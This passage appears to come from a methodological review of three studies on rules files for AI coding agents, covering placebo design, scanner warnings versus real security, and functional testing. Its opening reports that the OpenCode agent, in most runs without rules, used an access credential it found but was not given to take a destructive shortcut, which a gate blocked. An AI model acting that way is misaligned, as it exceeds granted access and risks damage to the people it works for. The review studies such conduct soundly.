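One result suggests that the rules file did change behaviour. In all five runs without the file, and in four of five with the neutral file, OpenCode used an access credential it had found in the scenarios with a destructive shortcut. With the rules file, which said not to use credentials that the task had not supplied, it tried once in five runs, and the gate blocked the request. The difference between five in five and one in five has a p-value of about 0.05. Dhuri reports a dozen secondary measures like this, so at least one could easily look this striking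 by chance. He rightly treats the result as something to test in the next study.

Preregistration did not prevent the script error. Dhuri wrote in his notes on three days that the script matched the plan, and he found the mistake more than two weeks after the runs, when he read the gate's logs. The analysis code he had written in advance could not have revealed the mistake, because it did not count the gate's blocks. But anyone can see from the published plan which comparison is missing. Without the plan, he could have presented the zeros in both arms as a finding.

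### A tester who wrote the rules and the tests

Dhuri wrote the rules file, the tasks and the hidden tests, and he scored the results alone. This would normally be a reason to doubt the results, but the main ones went against his predictions. He had predicted that the file would reduce bugs and would lower scores on the hidden tests by no more than five points. The raw warnings supported the first prediction, but he discarded all 31 of them. He found partial support for one of his nine hypotheses, with one agent only, and reached no verdict on the other eight.

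He also left himself little room to change the tests or analysis after seeing the results, and he took the outcomes from records that the agents could not alter. He published the transcripts, scoring sheets and scripts, so a sceptic can rescore the whole experiment. A published table of 19 entries compares the plan with what happened.

The scoring of agents' messages was weaker. A script searched the messages for certain phrases, and in the blind pass Dhuri judged only the messages it flagged. The script found 7 of the 28 messages in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive action. Dhuri found the other 21 after opening the key that showed which arm each message came from. No verdict depends on these counts, but a team that screens transcripts by keyword should also read a sample of those that weren't flagged.

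His authorship mainly limits how far the results generalise. He adapted the file from his earlier study, so no working team had refined it, and the applications are tiny. A critic could say that the problem was one badly written rule rather than rules files in general. He answers that a team writes one file for every agent, and that a control should not depend on which agent reads it. Both points are fair. Rewriting one line might well remove the loss, but the team would have to know which line, and three of the four agents gave no sign that anything was wrong.

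The title overstates the evidence about boundaries. A rules file is only text, so it cannot block an action, and showing this needed no experiment. The missing runs should have tested whether a file makes an agent less likely to attempt the action, which remains an open question. Dhuri acknowledges that he could not test it.

Cost was a minor issue. For Claude Code, the rules file added about 3 cents to a task that cost 78 cents without it. The neutral file added about the same, so the extra cost probably came from having a file rather than from its rules. Codex CLI used about 9% more tokens (the units of text that models process) with the rules than with the neutral file, perhaps because it was building the extra requirement.

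### Cisco's security rules

In *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer*, Bartlett tested Project CodeGuard, a set of security rules for AI coding tools. The experiment was much larger than Dhuri's, but it measured only scanner warnings, so the false alarms in Dhuri's study are a reason to read its results with caution. Bartlett works for Cisco, which developed the rules and donated them to the Coalition for Secure AI in February 2026 (CoSAI 2026).

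Bartlett gave 2,717 programming prompts to each of two agents built on GPT-5, one with no tools and one that could look up 22 CodeGuard rules on subjects such as cryptography and checking user input. The static analyser Semgrep then scanned all 5,434 pieces of code, and a second analyser, CodeQL, scanned those it was suited to. The scans produced 415 warnings for the agent without the rules and 264 for the agent with them, 36% fewer.

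In absolute terms, that is a fall from about 15.3 warnings per 100 snippets to 9.7. A snippet can have several warnings, so the share with none at all is also informative:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Warnings per 100 snippets, without rules | With rules | Clean snippets, without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's own templates | 680 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| SecurityEval | 121 | 54.5 | 22.3 | 68.6% | 85.1% |
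| CyberSecEval | 1,916 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 91.2% | 93.1% |
| All three | 2,717 | 15.3 | 9.7 | 89.6% | 92.5% |

(The clean shares in the last row are calculated from the others.)

On CyberSecEval, the largest benchmark, the rules raised the share of clean snippets by 1.9 percentage points, or about one snippet in 50. The headline relative fall of 36% is also accurate, and would help a team estimate how many warnings it will have to review. A team deciding whether to trust unreviewed code would care more that most snippets were clean without the rules and that about 7% still had a warning with them.

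#### What the comparison credits to the rules

Both agents received every prompt, so prompt difficulty cannot explain the difference between them. Cisco designed its own templates to match the subjects its rules cover, which favors the rules, but Bartlett also used two benchmarks written by other people. The templates did not inflate the headline result much, since warnings still fell from 308 to 199, or 35%, without them.

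The p-values for the three benchmarks range from 0.002 to 0.012. The p-value for Cisco's templates is probably too low, because prompts from the same template are not independent. Even so, three separate benchmarks show a fall, and chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

It is less clear that the content of the rules caused the difference. The two agents had different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. The first told the agent only to generate the requested code, without explanations. The second also told it to check its tools for relevant guidelines before writing anything. Bartlett sensibly left the word "security" out of this instruction to avoid priming the model. But an instruction to stop and consult guidelines might make a model more careful whatever the guidelines contain.

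A placebo would have separated the two explanations. A third agent could have had the same system prompt and a tool that returned guidance of similar length on a topic such as naming variables. The concern is realistic because Zhang and colleagues' randomly chosen rules files did as well as expert ones. The missing placebo matters less to a team deciding whether to install CodeGuard as a package, because the package includes the instruction.

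#### Fewer warnings and safer code

Warnings can fall without the code becoming any safer, especially if the rules and the scanner target the same patterns.

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured how far scanner warnings can differ from actual security. They used scanners to guide three models, sometimes with the same Semgrep rules as Bartlett, and checked the finished programs' security separately. On a benchmark of 73 Python tasks, the share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. The separate check confirmed a significant security gain in only two of them.

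Even in one of those two, the gain was much smaller than the scanner results indicated. The share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose by 47 points, from 10.0% to 57.1%, while the share that worked and were secure rose by 12 points, from 52.5% to 64.4%. A version in which the model reviewed its own code without a scanner reached 63.5%, which again suggests that a second look can account for much of a tool's apparent benefit.

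It is reasonable to expect that vulnerabilities fell by less than 36%, but these results don't mean that only a sixth of Cisco's improvement is real. Lunghi and colleagues showed the models the scanner's warnings, which makes it easier to pass the scan without fixing anything, whereas CodeGuard's agent saw only rules. The separate check was done by an AI judge, which agreed with each of two human experts on about three quarters of a sample. In addition, 73 tasks are too few to detect a modest gain.

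Scanners also miss many real flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by SecurityEval's creators on code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people who read the code found it in 74%. A "clean" snippet in Cisco's results, meaning one where the scanners found nothing, could therefore still be vulnerable.

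#### Whether the code still worked

The most serious gap is that Bartlett reports no test of whether the code worked. Broken code often passes a security scan, and an empty program always does. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that neither SecurityEval nor CyberSecEval checks whether code works, so using outside benchmarks did not fill this gap.

In Bartlett's example, the prompt asked for code to decode some incoming data and return it. Without the rules, the agent used Python's pickle format, which can run an attacker's code when it loads data. With the rules, it used JSON, which is safer and normally the better choice. But if the program sending the data uses pickle, the new version can't read it. The prompt doesn't name the format, so only a functional test or a person who knew the wider system could show whether the agent had fixed the program or broken it.

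This problem has been large in other research. Lunghi and colleagues describe one method that cut the share of programs with Semgrep warnings from 74.0% to 1.4% on their smallest model, but 52% of the resulting programs were broken and had no warnings. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that CodeQL rated 98.5% of one method's output secure, but only 15.5% was both secure and functional. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), the methods tested improved security mainly by removing the risky code or producing irrelevant output.

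GPT-5 with a list of rules probably breaks code much less often than those methods did, but even a low rate could matter. The rules produced about 80 more clean snippets out of 2,717. If they also broke 3% of all snippets, they would have broken about as many as they cleaned.

The gap would be fairly easy to close. Santos de Moura and colleagues use CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks that checks each program with functional tests and simulated attacks. Bartlett could run both agents on it and report the share of programs that pass both. The rerun should also use a current model, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that newer models in all seven families they studied write more code that is both functional and secure, which leaves fewer flaws for the rules to prevent.

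Cisco had an interest in a good result, and the 36% figure is the most flattering accurate summary of the data. But Bartlett also reports the results for each benchmark, including the small change in CyberSecEval's clean share, and lists most of the study's limits: scanners make errors in both directions, no security expert reviewed each snippet, the agents were simpler than commercial ones, and only one model was tested. He doesn't mention the lack of functional tests or say how much the extra tool calls cost.

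### Rules files that developers had written

Gloaguen and colleagues did test whether the code worked. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. In one part of the study, the agents tried to fix bugs from popular Python projects, either with no rules file or with one that a language model had written. For the other part, the researchers collected 138 tasks from less popular projects whose developers had written their own rules files. The agents attempted these tasks with no rules file, with a model-written file, and with the developers' file.

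An AI agent wrote the tests for the 138 tasks so that they would fail on the old code and pass once the developers' real fix was in place. The researchers then inspected every task and, in 25 cases, loosened tests that required more than the task did, such as the exact wording of an error message. This was useful because a test that is too strict can fail a correct solution.

| Tasks solved | No file | Developers' file | Model-written file |
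|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 55.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 53.6% | 47.1% |

The rows vary a good deal. Developers' files seem to raise Qwen3-30B-Coder's score by 7.9 points, and model-written files seem to lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 8.0. Each difference amounts to 11 tasks, and each agent attempted each task only once per arm, so neither difference reliably predicts how that model would do on other tasks.

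The average gain with developers' files was 2.4 points. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly one point worse to six points better, and allowing for tasks that share a project might widen it. The data are therefore compatible with a gain many teams would welcome, although Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that rules files don't improve performance. Confirming a true gain of 2.4 points with 80% power would take about five times as many tasks.

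For someone testing a governance tool, the result is more useful as evidence about a drawback, because it suggests that the average loss for developers' files is no more than a point or two.

#### Why the files cost more

Model-written files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. These increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. When changes in success rate are included, the cost per solved task in the second part rose by about 27% with model-written files and by up to 14% with developers' files.

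Agents with a file cost more because they ran more tests, searched more of the project and read more files. Overviews of the project's structure, which coding-agent companies recommend, did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

The study had no placebo, but the researchers removed one section at a time from the model-written files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the section on testing, costs fell by 21% in one set of tasks and 16% in the other, and the success rate did not change significantly. This result supports the claim that particular instructions cause the extra cost more strongly than the overall comparison does. The additional testing could still be useful if it catches faults that the benchmark's own tests don't cover.

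The researchers also tried deleting each project's other documentation. Model-written files then raised the success rate by 2.7% on average, not counting Claude Code, which was left out to save money. A plausible explanation is that these files otherwise mostly repeat what an agent can read elsewhere. A team whose project is poorly documented or uses a language less common than Python might therefore benefit more than the main results suggest.

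The cost finding may not hold everywhere. Dhuri cites a study by Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) in which rules files reduced running time and output tokens. Khatri mentions efficiency gains for Codex-family agents. In Dhuri's own experiment, a short file added only 4% to Claude Code's costs on small applications.

The study's abstract has been revised, so people who quote it should check which version they are reading. An abstract on the website of Gloaguen and colleagues says that unnecessary requirements can make tasks harder. The revised abstract omits that sentence and instead recommends evaluating any attempt to improve performance before deploying it. The revision fits the evidence better, because the agents did more work when they had the files but did not fail significantly more often.

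Gloaguen and colleagues measured task completion and left security for future work, so none of this shows whether rules files make agents safer.

### The three designs side by side

Some gaps in the table below are more serious than others. A study without a placebo can still show that a tool works, though not why, but a study without an independent outcome can't show that the tool works at all. A small sample is the easiest fault to fix, because anyone can add more runs to a sound design.

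| | Dhuri | Bartlett | Gloaguen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Rules file or no file; the runs without a gate are missing at three boundaries | Agent with rules and an added instruction, or neither | Developers' file, model-written file or no file |
| Placebo | Yes, a neutral file of similar length | No | No |
| Independent outcome | Yes, hidden tests and request logs, though the tests follow his reading of the tasks | No, scanner warnings only | Yes for task success; no measure of safety |
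| Blind scoring | Partly, by one person | Automatic scan, with no expert review of each snippet | Automatic tests |
| Sample size | 56 pairs; 45 runs per arm at the gated boundaries | 2,717 pairs | 138 tasks with developers' files, for each of four models, plus tasks from popular projects |
| Cost measured | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independence of the tester | Wrote the rules, tasks and tests; no commercial interest | Works for the company that developed the rules | Tested other developers' files, on tasks the researchers partly built |
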